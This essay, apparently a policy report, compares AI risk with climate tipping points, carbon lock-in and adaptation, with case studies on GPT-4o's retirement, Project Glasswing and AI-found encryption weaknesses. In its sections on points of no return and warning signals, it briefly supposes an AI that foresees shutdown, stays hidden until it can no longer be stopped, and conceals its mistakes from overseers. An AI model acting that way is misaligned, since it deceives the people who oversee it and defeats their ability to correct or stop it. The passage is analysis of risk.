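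For this reason, an irreversible release is usually not a point of no return in Kokotajlo's sense. Developers have published hundreds of models that nobody can withdraw, yet people can still reduce the risks from AI. A release would be a point of no return only if the model could do so much damage that later defences would come too late. How close open-weight models are to that level depends on their capabilities, not on the permanence of the copies.

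### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their future without any AI system seizing power. Governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can fill most of these roles, institutions will have less reason to care about what people want.

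If a government came to raise most of its money by taxing AI companies, a general strike would cost it little, so workers would have less bargaining power. The companies could use their wealth to influence new laws, and people who had lost their jobs would depend on payments from the same government. Each loss of influence would make the others harder to reverse.

This process need not look like a disaster, since the economy could grow throughout while services became cheaper and better. It would become irreversible once people who wanted to change course no longer had the money, votes or skills to do it. They might find out only years later, when they tried and failed.

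People could probably still reverse gradual disempowerment early on. An office that has let AI make its decisions for two years can go back to its old methods, because experienced staff still work there. After twenty years, perhaps nobody would know how. Gradual disempowerment thus resembles a slow tipping element, which can avoid tipping if an overshoot is short enough. Economic dependence would also make reversal more expensive each year.

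The argument depends on how much institutions serve people because the institutions need them. Many countries that live on oil revenue need little tax from their citizens and give them little say, which offers some support for the argument. But Norway had a strong democracy before it found oil and still has one. Voting rights, courts and habits of fairness may protect people even when their labour is worth less. Nobody has tested whether they would still protect people if AI could do nearly all work.

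If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will spread slowly, people will have more time to notice and resist any loss of influence, but a slow loss is also easier to get used to.

### An escape that stays hidden

In a sudden loss of control, the time between the change becoming irreversible and becoming visible would be less predictable. If an AI system of the kind that Bengio and colleagues fear could foresee that people would shut it down, it would have a reason to stay hidden until they no longer could. The takeover might become visible within hours, or only after years of apparently normal service.

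The outcome might also become irreversible before the agent escapes. In Kokotajlo's example, the confined agent has done nothing yet, but several competitors are about to release similar agents and there is too little time to persuade them to stop. Preventing the outcome would require changing the competitors' plans, which better monitoring of the first agent would not do.

The 2026 escapes from testing environments are weak evidence about a more capable system. They show that today's models can cross a boundary without causing a permanent loss of control, but not how large an escape people could survive. A scientist can make a comparable estimate for an ice sheet from its size and speed, but nobody has an equivalent formula for AI.

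### How strong the evidence is

In 2025 Armstrong McKay and colleagues graded their confidence that each part of the climate system can tip. High confidence requires several independent lines of evidence, such as models, physical theory and signs of tipping in the distant past. The Greenland ice sheet meets this standard. It partly collapsed between 130,000 and 115,000 years ago, when the planet was probably no more than about 1.5 °C warmer than before industrialisation. Low confidence means that tipping is conceivable in simple models but has only weak precedents or none.

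By this standard, a permanent loss of control over AI would rate low at best. The evidence for it consists of scenarios, some laboratory results and a few minor incidents, and no earlier society has built such systems. Gradual disempowerment has partial precedents in countries whose rulers didn't need their people, but those countries had neighbours, and many later changed. The permanence of published model weights would rate high, because people have observed it directly. An outcome with a low rating is still possible, since the rating only describes the strength of the evidence.

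Estimates of climate thresholds remain imprecise even with good physical models. In 2008, scientists put the warming threshold for West Antarctica at 3.5 to 5.5 °C. By 2022 the estimate was 1 to 3 °C, entirely below the old range. For the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), the range widened from 3.5–5.5 °C to 1.4–8 °C. If fourteen years of research can change estimates of physical thresholds this much, a confident date for a point of no return in AI deserves a lot of suspicion.

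### Warning signals and fast change

Some tipping elements may give a warning. A system close to its threshold recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its present state better predicts its next one. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains how scientists look for this in long records. Suppose a stable ocean current loses half of any disturbance within a year, but near its threshold it might lose only a tenth. If the random disturbances stay the same size, the variance of the current's strength roughly quadruples. Scientists have found such signals in western Greenland, the North Atlantic and the Amazon.

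The signals are disputed. More recent studies of the Amazon have found a patchier loss of resilience, and statistical tests of the AMOC can raise false alarms. Ecologists often lack records long and accurate enough for the methods, according to *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026).

The usual signals also fail when a system tips because conditions change too fast. Hastings and colleagues describe ecosystems that can cope with a slow change but collapse if the same change happens quickly. Fang and colleagues give an example from a simple model of the Earth's temperature. When a setting changes at a rate of 0.16, the model stays close to its normal state. At 0.18, it tips, although the setting starts and ends at the same values in both cases. The speed of the change determines whether such a system tips, so no particular temperature is the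 threshold.

This type of tipping may be the closest climate comparison for AI. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, the problem is that capabilities improve much faster than the methods for aligning them. The same capabilities might be safe if they arrived over fifty years. If so, slowing AI down could prevent a point of no return rather than only postpone it. But this is only an analogy, since nobody has measured a critical speed for AI progress.

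AI also lacks the data that the climate signals need. The nearest equivalent might be a record of how long people take to notice and correct an AI system's mistakes. If companies kept such a record and the times grew steadily longer, they would have some reason to think control was weakening. They still wouldn't know how long was too long, and a system that hid its mistakes would make control look stronger than it was.

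### Why an absence of harm is weak reassurance

A coastal town can't learn from its tide gauge whether the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet is already unavoidable. The gauge measures how far the sea has risen, but the decision that matters is about how much future rise becomes unavoidable. Similarly, a lack of visible harm from AI is good evidence that the models released so far have not caused a catastrophe, but it doesn't show how much time is left to prevent one.

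A quiet year doesn't show that time is running out, and treating every quiet year as a sign of hidden danger makes the claim of danger impossible to disprove. Climate scientists have an independent reason to worry about West Antarctica, because they can measure the slope of the rock under the ice and the temperature of the nearby ocean. For AI, the reason has to come from what models can do and how well people can control them.

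The comparison is most useful for irreversible decisions, such as publishing a model's weights. Before publication, the model has usually harmed nobody outside the company, so the lack of harm doesn't show whether it is safe. The developer has to rely on tests of the model's capabilities, and the last chance to act on the results is before the first download.

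## Lock-in of power plants and of AI deployments

Lock-in occurs when past investment, habits and rules make it hard to change course. It is weaker than irreversibility, such as the melting of an ice sheet that nobody can quickly restore. An owner can close a coal plant in a day, but most keep their plants running for decades, and this lock-in explains much of the delay in cutting emissions. AI developers replace their models far more often than power companies replace their plants, so AI might be easier to redirect. That depends on whether people are locked into particular models or into relying on AI at all.

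### How economies came to depend on fossil fuels

In 2000, industrial countries were still burning a lot of coal and oil even though cleaner equipment existed, some of which would have saved money. The business scholar Gregory Unruh, in *Understanding carbon lock-in* (2000), attributed this to equipment, companies, rules and habits that had developed together and supported one another. One of his main examples is the car.

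In 1885 the petrol engine seemed less promising than steam or electric motors because it was noisy, complicated and dangerous. It won partly by luck. Petrol was a cheap by-product of making kerosene, and steam cars lost their water supply when towns closed their horse troughs. Once petrol cars were ahead, every sale strengthened their lead, because factories spread their costs over more cars, engineers learned from experience, and buyers became confident that the technology would last.

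Other people then organised their work and lives around the petrol car. General Motors divided engine development among 22 teams, each responsible for one part of a petrol engine. Universities opened departments of highway engineering. Banks preferred to lend to established companies, and cement makers, motoring clubs and brick manufacturers lobbied for more roads. A company with a better kind of vehicle would also have needed new filling stations, mechanics and suppliers, and none of them had much reason to move first.

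Unruh describes carbon lock-in as persistent but not permanent. Unruh (2002) later argued that breaking it may require forces from outside the system. His account is a narrative and doesn't measure how strong lock-in is, but researchers can quantify it, at least for the equipment.

### The emissions a coal plant commits

Committed emissions are the carbon dioxide that existing equipment will emit if its owners keep using it as they have in the past, until the end of its normal life. For a power plant,

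committed emissions = capacity × use × emissions rate × remaining life

A one-gigawatt coal plant running at 60% of capacity generates about 5.3 million megawatt-hours a year. If each megawatt-hour releases 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the plant emits about 4.7 million tonnes a year, or 190 million tonnes over 40 years. Closing it after 25 years would avoid about 71 million tonnes.

Coal plants are hard to close early because their owners have already paid for them. An existing plant is worth running if it earns more than it costs in fuel, wages and repairs, whereas a new wind farm must also earn back the cost of building it, so a coal plant can still make money even if nobody would build it today.

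Tong, Zhang and colleagues made this calculation for the whole world as of 2018 in *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target* (2019). They assumed that power plants last 40 years and cars 15. Existing equipment would then emit another 658 billion tonnes of CO₂, including 358 billion from power plants, and add about 0.3 °C of warming. Power plants planned or under construction would emit a further 188 billion tonnes.

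The estimate ranges from 226 billion to 1,479 billion tonnes, depending on how long and how hard owners run their equipment, though few owners could recover their costs at the low end. Retiring equipment five years early would avoid 70 to 100 billion tonnes, or 0.03 to 0.05 °C of warming. Using power plants and factories less would have a similar effect. Tong and colleagues found that power and industrial equipment produced more than three-quarters of committed emissions but made up less than a quarter of the value of all the equipment. Retiring it early is therefore cheaper, per tonne avoided, than scrapping cars.

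The margin for new plants has since shrunk. In November 2025 the Global Carbon Project estimated that people could emit only another 170 billion tonnes of CO2 if warming was to stay below 1.5 °C. About 900 new coal plants like the one in the example would use all of that. Additions of coal capacity still reached a ten-year high in 2025, according to Locke's *From the Executive Director*, a report from the research group Global Energy Monitor.

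Future emissions also depend heavily on how long equipment lasts. In 2018, industry and road transport each emitted about 6 billion tonnes. But existing industrial equipment was committed to emitting 162 billion tonnes over its remaining life, against 64 billion for all transport, mainly because vehicles last about a third as long. *Carbon Lock-In* (Seto, Davis and colleagues, 2016) also lists long lifetimes and large capital costs among the reasons economies get locked into carbon emissions so easily.

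### How long the parts of an AI system last

Most of the equipment behind AI has a much shorter life than a power plant. The ranges below are approximate, and practice varies between companies:

| Part | Rough life | What makes it costly to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A few months to two years | Users' preferences; software adjusted to the model |
| Chips | Five or six years in company accounts | Purchase price |
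| Software built on a model | Years, sometimes decades | New tests; links to other software |
| Contracts and leases | A few years to about 20 | Payments due whether or not the customer needs the service |
| Data-centre buildings | 20 to 40 years | Construction cost; few other uses |
| Staff skills | A whole career, with practice | Years of training |

Chips often become outdated before they break, because newer ones do more work with the same electricity. Like the owner of an old coal plant, the owner of outdated chips will keep using them as long as customers pay more than the running costs.

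But a data centre has no equivalent of a coal plant's emissions rate. A coal plant can burn little except coal, so its design largely determines the harm it does. A data centre's chips can run a new model as soon as someone installs it, and people can use them as easily for safety research as for training a dangerous model. Multiplying the chips' capacity by their remaining life gives an amount of computing, which is a poor measure of harm. Because of this flexibility, Larsen and Dean could propose shifting computing power from research to customers without closing any data centres.

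Staff skills are harder to replace than chips. A radiologist needs about five years of specialist training after medical school. If hospitals had followed Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists and changed their minds in 2021, they could have bought different software within months, but the first new radiologists would have qualified around 2026.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

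OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. When GPT-5 replaced it in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users objected so strongly that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of them had needed more time to switch models for work such as developing creative ideas. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, but business customers could still use the model in their custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

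Some users felt they were losing a person. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the protest, quotes someone who had named the chatbot Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Others said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety or depression. A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models and Its Impact* (2025) reported crying all morning. But some people simply found GPT-5 worse at reasoning and wanted a choice of models.

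These comments come from people upset enough to write, so they don't show how most users felt. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That figure probably understates the model's popularity, because OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers, and 0.1% of ChatGPT's users could still be hundreds of thousands of people.

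Attachment of this kind could make a dangerous model harder to withdraw. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to fight its retirement. In this case they delayed it by six months, although closing a coal plant only six months late would be a success for climate policy.

Companies may have written instructions, tests and other software around the quirks of one model, and a new model can break them. OpenAI offers organisations older models for a limited time while they adapt (*Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*). Adapting is a nuisance, but it usually takes much less time than replacing a power station.

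The retirement of GPT-4o is good evidence that people are only weakly locked into a particular model, but it is much less informative about whether they could do without AI. By February nearly all of ChatGPT's users had already moved to another OpenAI model, and retiring GPT-4o did not make them less dependent on the company.

### The debt behind the data centres

Much of the funding for AI is committed for longer than any model stays in use. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice the 2025 total. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) adds that the industry is borrowing more than the British government when chip makers and data-centre operators are included.

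The cloud companies have commitments besides bonds. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) reports that the Bank of England put their potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion once it included leases, guarantees and promised purchases.

*The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a similar count by the US Federal Reserve for seven large technology companies. The Fed found that the companies had signed more than $1 trillion in leases that had not yet started. They had another $2 trillion or more in guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, under which a customer pays for a service even if it doesn't use it. The total is a maximum that could fall due over many years, so it isn't directly comparable with ordinary debt.

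Some of the money circulates within the industry. A chip maker may invest in a smaller AI company that then buys its chips with borrowed money. Fan (樊, 2026) explains in *美联储重磅报告*, a Chinese summary of the Federal Reserve's report, that the chips serve as security for the loan and that the chip maker often guarantees their future value. If demand for AI fell, the chip maker could lose sales, its investment and the money it had promised to lenders at once.

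This debt could cause lock-in much as road building did. Life insurers and bond funds hold some of the riskier loans to data-centre developers, and the largest American banks have close to $1 trillion at stake in technology companies and related businesses. They all lose money if data centres stand idle, so they have a reason to oppose laws that would slow AI down. The opinion essay *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs* (Feeley, 2026) predicts that the US government will end up carrying the risk. The government would then also have a financial interest in selling more AI. This is still speculation, as no government has yet had to rescue these lenders.

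Debt makes a gradual, planned slowdown in AI harder, but it also makes a sudden, unplanned one more likely. If AI companies earned less than their lenders expect, lenders would stop making new loans, and construction might stop faster than any regulator could halt it. Coal plants seldom lose finance so suddenly, because demand for electricity is steady and many plants sell it at prices that regulators set.

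### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem with any new technology. At first people can change it easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. He cited an early twentieth-century British royal commission that considered dust from untarred roads the car's most serious problem. Nobody on the commission could have known how cars would affect the climate, and by the time scientists did, whole cities depended on cars.

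Climate policy is now at the late stage of this dilemma. Scientists know the effects of carbon dioxide well, and the difficulty is the cost of replacing what people have built. The effects of AI are still uncertain, while the cost of changing course is lower but rising. The faster organisations come to rely on AI, the less time governments will have to correct a harm after discovering it, before doing so becomes expensive.

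Collingridge advised people to choose technologies that they could correct cheaply after discovering a mistake, because he didn't think better forecasts would solve the problem. By that standard, AI models that a developer can replace in a few months are much better than power plants that run for 40 years. But following this advice doesn't help if something harmful passes from each model to the next.

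### How models might pass on beliefs

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes one way this could happen. Developers train language models on what people write and on which answers they prefer. The models then influence what people believe, and the next models learn from those people. A user who hears their own opinion from a chatbot may take it as independent confirmation and become more confident. The next model picks up that confidence and passes it on to others.

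The study describes this loop with a simple mathematical model. One AI system advises *n* people who are each trying to estimate the same unknown quantity from their own noisy measurements. The system gives each person's opinion a weight *a* compared with its own, and each person gives the system's opinion a weight *b*. The group becomes certain of a wrong answer if

*n* × *a* × *b* > 1

Below that level, everyone eventually reaches the truth. The threshold works like a feedback gain of 1 in the climate. With 100 people, weights of just over 0.1 on each side exceed it. However, the formula assumes that people never notice they are hearing their own views repeated. It also leaves out fact-checking and anything that AI learns from sources other than its users. In a larger group, each person's opinion would probably carry less weight.

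The researchers then simulated the loop with 100 artificial people, all played by a small OpenAI model. Each started with an opinion taken from an online debating forum, on subjects such as whether a shrinking population would benefit the young. In every round they consulted an authority that seemed to be an expert but only summarised the group's own opinions. On all four subjects the group ended up close to one extreme. This shows that the loop can work, but the simulated people were told to trust the authority and never received any new evidence. Because the same model played everyone, its own tendencies may also have pushed the group together.

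The most relevant evidence comes from Qiu and colleagues' analysis of 837,989 real conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI models on a free website over about a year. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5, which gives the hypothesis mixed support.

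They also looked at what happened when the website switched to a newer version of a model. On their main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards at all three switches they could study, though the result for one switch was less clear on other measures. Among the most active 1% of users, variety fell after updates on all six measures, but only two declines were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occurred. They also measured which ideas people brought up, not what they believed. Someone who learns that a chatbot is good at one kind of question may ask it about fewer subjects without changing any opinions. Still, the study gives a reason to doubt that replacing a model gives its users a fresh start. If the hypothesis is right, each new version carries old beliefs forward and strengthens them.

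### What replacement can and can't change

The history of the car supports both sides of the argument about AI lock-in. Cars last about 15 years, so a better design can reach most drivers within two decades. From the mid-1970s, American rules led manufacturers to fit new cars with catalytic converters, which remove much of the pollution from exhaust, and older cars without them gradually disappeared. But the United States has replaced its cars many times and still depends on driving, because its roads and suburbs remain.

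AI developers could correct a fault much faster than car makers. If a law required a new safeguard, a company could add it to its next model and withdraw the old one, and nearly all users of the service would have it within months. The main exception is a model whose weights outsiders have already downloaded. Lock-in is therefore much weaker in AI than in energy for harms that come from how a particular model behaves.

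Replacing AI models does much less to reduce harms that come from relying on AI at all. Microsoft has repeatedly replaced old versions of Windows with new ones, but companies kept buying Windows because their other software needed it. The Bank of England has a similar concern about AI, warning that shared technologies and providers are tying financial companies more closely together. If several banks used the same developer's models, a fault in a new version could affect all of them at once, even if the developer released updates often.

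Better models may even deepen this kind of dependence and add to the gradual loss of human influence, because each can take over work that its predecessor could not do. A power company can replace coal with wind and still deliver the same electricity, but an office whose experienced staff have left won't recover their skills by switching to a safer model.

Companies have signed contracts worth trillions of dollars in the expectation that AI will do far more work than it does now, but in 2025 it assisted at most 3.5% of American working hours. Because dependence on AI is still limited, most organisations can follow Collingridge's advice fairly cheaply, for instance by signing shorter contracts and testing whether their software works with another company's model. Maintaining human skills costs more. A hospital that keeps training radiologists pays for it every year, but can stop using an AI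 system that proves unreliable.

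## Whether the division between mitigation and adaptation carries over

The division between mitigation and adaptation is useful for AI as well as for climate, but people have far less time to adapt to AI. Mitigation reduces the cause of a harm, for instance by cutting emissions or restricting a dangerous model. Adaptation reduces the damage once the cause is present. A hospital that keeps training radiologists is adapting, because it accepts that AI will spread and prepares for some of it to fail. Governments plan and pay for climate mitigation and adaptation separately, whereas one decision about an AI model can serve both purposes.

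### Why climate policy keeps the two apart

A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally no matter where it comes from, so countries can cut emissions wherever that costs least, while a sea wall protects only the coast behind it.

Mitigation and adaptation also differ in who pays for them. Every country shares the benefit of one country's emissions cuts, so each would prefer the others to go first. A rich city that builds a flood barrier keeps nearly all of the benefit and needs no treaty to build it. Poor countries have just as much reason to build barriers, but many can't afford them and depend on money from abroad, although they did least to cause the warming.

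The benefits of mitigation and adaptation also arrive at different times. Closing a one-gigawatt coal plant 15 years early prevents roughly 0.00003 °C of warming over those 15 years, which is too little for anyone living near the plant to notice. A flood barrier protects people from the day it opens, though they will have to raise it as the sea rises.

### Gore's change of mind

Climate campaigners long treated adaptation as surrender, because they feared that talk of sea walls would weaken the case for cutting emissions. *Notes from the other existential risk* quotes Al Gore, soon to be US vice-president, who in 1992 called the belief that people can adapt to almost anything "a kind of laziness, an arrogant faith in our ability to react in time". Gore had come to support adaptation by 2008, but by then it had received too little money and attention for decades.

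The United Nations Environment Programme's *Adaptation Gap Report 2025* estimates that developing countries will need $310 billion a year for adaptation by 2035 based on modelled costs, or $365 billion based on the countries' own plans. In 2023 they received $26 billion in international public finance for adaptation, down from $28 billion. The estimated need is 12 to 14 times what they received. That ratio compares a future need with past funding and excludes countries' own spending, so today's shortfall is probably smaller, but it is still very large.

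At the Glasgow climate conference in 2021, governments set a goal of doubling adaptation finance to about $40 billion by 2025. They will miss it on current trends, according to UNEP's *Developing countries will need US$310 billion annually for climate change adaptation* (2025). UNEP's researchers want the money to come as grants, because loans would make it even harder for vulnerable countries to invest, according to Global Issues' *‘Yawning gap’ remains between climate adaptation funds and funding pledges* (2025). Much of the planning has gone better than the financing. IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, reports that 172 of 197 countries have an adaptation plan, policy or strategy, although 36 countries' plans are out of date.

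Gore's worry that we won't react in time applies better to AI than to the climate, because a coastal city usually has decades to raise a sea wall, while a company may have only months to repair its software.

### Five steps from a model to a harm

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) proposed a similar division for AI and compared it with the one in climate policy. They define adaptation as reducing the harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or who has them. They call anything that changes the capabilities or their spread a capability-modifying intervention, which corresponds to mitigation.

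They describe five steps between a new model and the damage it does. People can intervene before each step. One of their examples is spear phishing, in which a criminal uses a message written for a particular person to break into an organisation's computers:

| Step | Spear-phishing example | Type of response | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that writes convincing messages | Mitigation | Train the model to refuse harmful requests |
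| Diffusion | Criminals gain access to the model | Mitigation | Release it in stages; ban customers who abuse it |
| Use | They write to the staff of an arms manufacturer | Avoidance | Make staff names and contact details harder to find |
| Initial harm | They get into the company's files | Defence | Train staff; require a colleague's approval to open sensitive files |
| Impact | They sell the designs to a foreign state | Remedy | Keep false documents among the real ones |

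The last three responses are forms of adaptation. Their effects multiply, because

expected loss = number of attacks × chance of success × loss per success

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed and each success costs $500,000. The expected annual loss is $10 million. If avoidance halves the number of attempts, defence halves the success rate and remedy halves the cost of each success, the loss falls to $1.25 million. But if a better model then lets the criminals make ten times as many attempts, the loss rises to $12.5 million, more than at the start. These measures may therefore become inadequate within a year as models improve.

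Some remedies don't involve technology, such as rerunning an election. Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have all done this, and Bernardi and colleagues suggest it as a last resort if there is strong evidence that someone has used AI to manipulate a vote.

Their main argument for adaptation is that mitigation gets harder as training gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. To keep restricting models of a given ability, a government would have to supervise ever smaller companies and perhaps, one day, individuals. Restrictions also stop useful work, since a model that refuses questions about viruses may hinder a terrorist but also hinders people who study disease.

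Bernardi and colleagues don't claim that the measures in their examples would work. They also point out that AI often contributes to harm indirectly, which makes its effects harder to trace than those of carbon dioxide or smoking. Even with smoking, governments took decades to act after most people understood the danger.

### How long the buffer lasts

In 2025 Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, gave adaptation a deadline. Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, describes an adaptation buffer, the period between a dangerous capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability. Defences have to be ready before that period ends. A good forecast lengthens it, because defenders can start before the capability exists. The test is then

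warning from a forecast + time the capability takes to spread ≥ time to build and install the defence

If a capability takes six months to spread, a three-month repair can be finished in time without any forecast, but a two-year overhaul of hospital computers can be finished in time only if someone predicts the capability at least 18 months before it appears.

Toner doesn't think governments can extend the buffer indefinitely. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. Toner asks readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until the traces in ordinary soil were enough. Inspectors would then have to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land. AI is closer to this imagined case than bomb-making is, because a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a gaming chip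 within a couple of years.

Toner therefore supports short delays that give defenders time to prepare, along with preparations such as stockpiling protective equipment for a pandemic or planning how to recover from a large cyberattack. In Toner's view, the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had already begun in 2025.

The length of the buffer depends largely on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. According to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the closest open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which trailed by 93 days. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

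Hacking ability appears to spread more slowly than general ability. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry ranks GLM-5.3 as the strongest open-weight model on Epoch AI's index, with a lag of six or seven months in cybersecurity. That lag is the best guide for defending networks, but the index combines several tests, so an open-weight model could catch up sooner on a particular kind of attack.

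The buffer can also end early. Toner warns that a new technique might suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. Defenders would then have no time between the new capability and its spread. Several dangers might also arrive within the same few years and require the same experts.

In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026).

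### Nine weeks for Mythos Preview

Project Glasswing is a large attempt to use an adaptation buffer. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to invited organisations so that they could repair software before attackers had a comparable model. By early June, about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). Fable 5, a model of the same class, became generally available on 9 June, nine weeks after the launch.

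Repairs had barely begun by then. Anthropic had also been scanning open-source software, which anyone can use and change and volunteers often maintain. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that, as of early June, maintainers had heard about 1,596 flaws and fixed 97 of them, or 6%. The release only partly ended the buffer, because Fable 5's safeguards pass requests about hacking to a weaker model. If open-weight models trail by six or seven months, the buffer would have ended in October or November.

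By 2 November maintainers had fixed many more flaws, but counts differ. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck found 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, a repair rate of about 4%. Anthropic's own dashboard for the same date lists 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported, or 12% (Anthropic, 2026).

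KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two counts, explains most of the difference. VulnCheck counted only the flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic's higher figure includes every flaw for which the maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered the report.

The trends differ even more. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 15 more fixes since early September. Over about the same period, Anthropic's count rose by 208 from the 421 noted in Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Anthropic's count is the better measure of protection, because a fix works even if its author doesn't reply to an email. But even by that count, maintainers had left nearly nine in ten reported flaws unfixed, and users still had to install the fixes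 that existed.

Human checking is the bottleneck. Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws by November, but outside security firms had checked only 6,376 of them, judging 94% of those to be real. To go faster, Anthropic began sending unchecked reports to maintainers who agreed to take them, which shifted the checking to the maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had examined, 19 described no vulnerability and six were confirmed as low-severity vulnerabilities.

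The models also overstate how severe flaws are. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high in severity, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Claude's ratings would therefore give a volunteer little help in deciding which flaw to fix first.

These numbers don't show that Glasswing failed. The ledger omits partners' repairs to their own products, and Anthropic reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches. Of the 442 published vulnerabilities that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic, attackers are known to have exploited only two. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and advertises its products at the end of its report, which may explain the report's harsh tone, though KIberblick found its individual figures correct.

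The security expert Bruce Schneier raises a different objection in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*. He denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. If he is right, attackers already had comparable tools in April, and withholding Mythos gave defenders less extra time than Anthropic thought.

Even a finished patch takes time to reach users. Poireault's magazine, Infosecurity, reported a finding by the ratings company Moody's that organisations typically take three months to patch vulnerabilities that attackers exploit. A buffer of six or seven months would then leave three or four months to find, check and repair the flaw, while the 93-day lag in general ability would leave no time for that work.

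### A switch that had already begun

The second case of 2026 concerns encryption, much of which relies on calculations that are easy to do and very hard to reverse. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but no known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the product in any useful time. Because a large quantum computer could, NIST, the US standards agency, began looking for replacements in 2016. In 2024 it published the first "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematical problems.

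On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first, and they are withholding their methods. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards, which had been several years away. Others have later dates, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*:

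| Who is switching | Target | Time after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027 | Up to 7 months |
| Google | 2029 | About 2 to 3 years |
| US federal agencies | 2030 (previously 2035) | About 3 to 4 years |

If open-weight models matched the unreleased ones after six or seven months, many people could look for the same weaknesses by June or July 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI would be ready just in time, but most of the US government would not. The time left to prepare could be shorter, because the companies made their discoveries "in recent months" and won't say exactly when. It could also be longer, because a model can match another's test scores without being able to repeat its best mathematical discovery.

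On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of sensitive US networks to speed up their switch to post-quantum cryptography. It has warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). An embassy can protect its future messages by switching, but not copies that someone has already taken. For those, it can only limit the harm, for example by changing any passwords the messages contain.

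Even so, defenders were better prepared than in Project Glasswing. Governments had spent a decade on new standards because they feared quantum computers, and the same standards now protect against a discovery by AI. Such early warning counts favorably under Toner's test, although the forecast was about quantum computers rather than AI. Encryption also has few standard methods, so one new standard can protect many systems, whereas each of Glasswing's thousands of flaws needs its own repair.

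The replacements may not last as long as their designers hoped. Otto reports that in the same week Anthropic published separate research that weakens the mathematics behind two of the new standards. Anthropic found no practical way to break them, but said it was "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview had already weakened HAWK in July. HAWK is a signature method designed to resist quantum computers, and no production system was using it.

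The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought the timing could hardly be better, because researchers can use AI to test new methods before everyone depends on them. In case a new method fails, the NSA also advises organisations to know where they use encryption and to be able to replace it quickly, so that another discovery would not require another decade of preparation.

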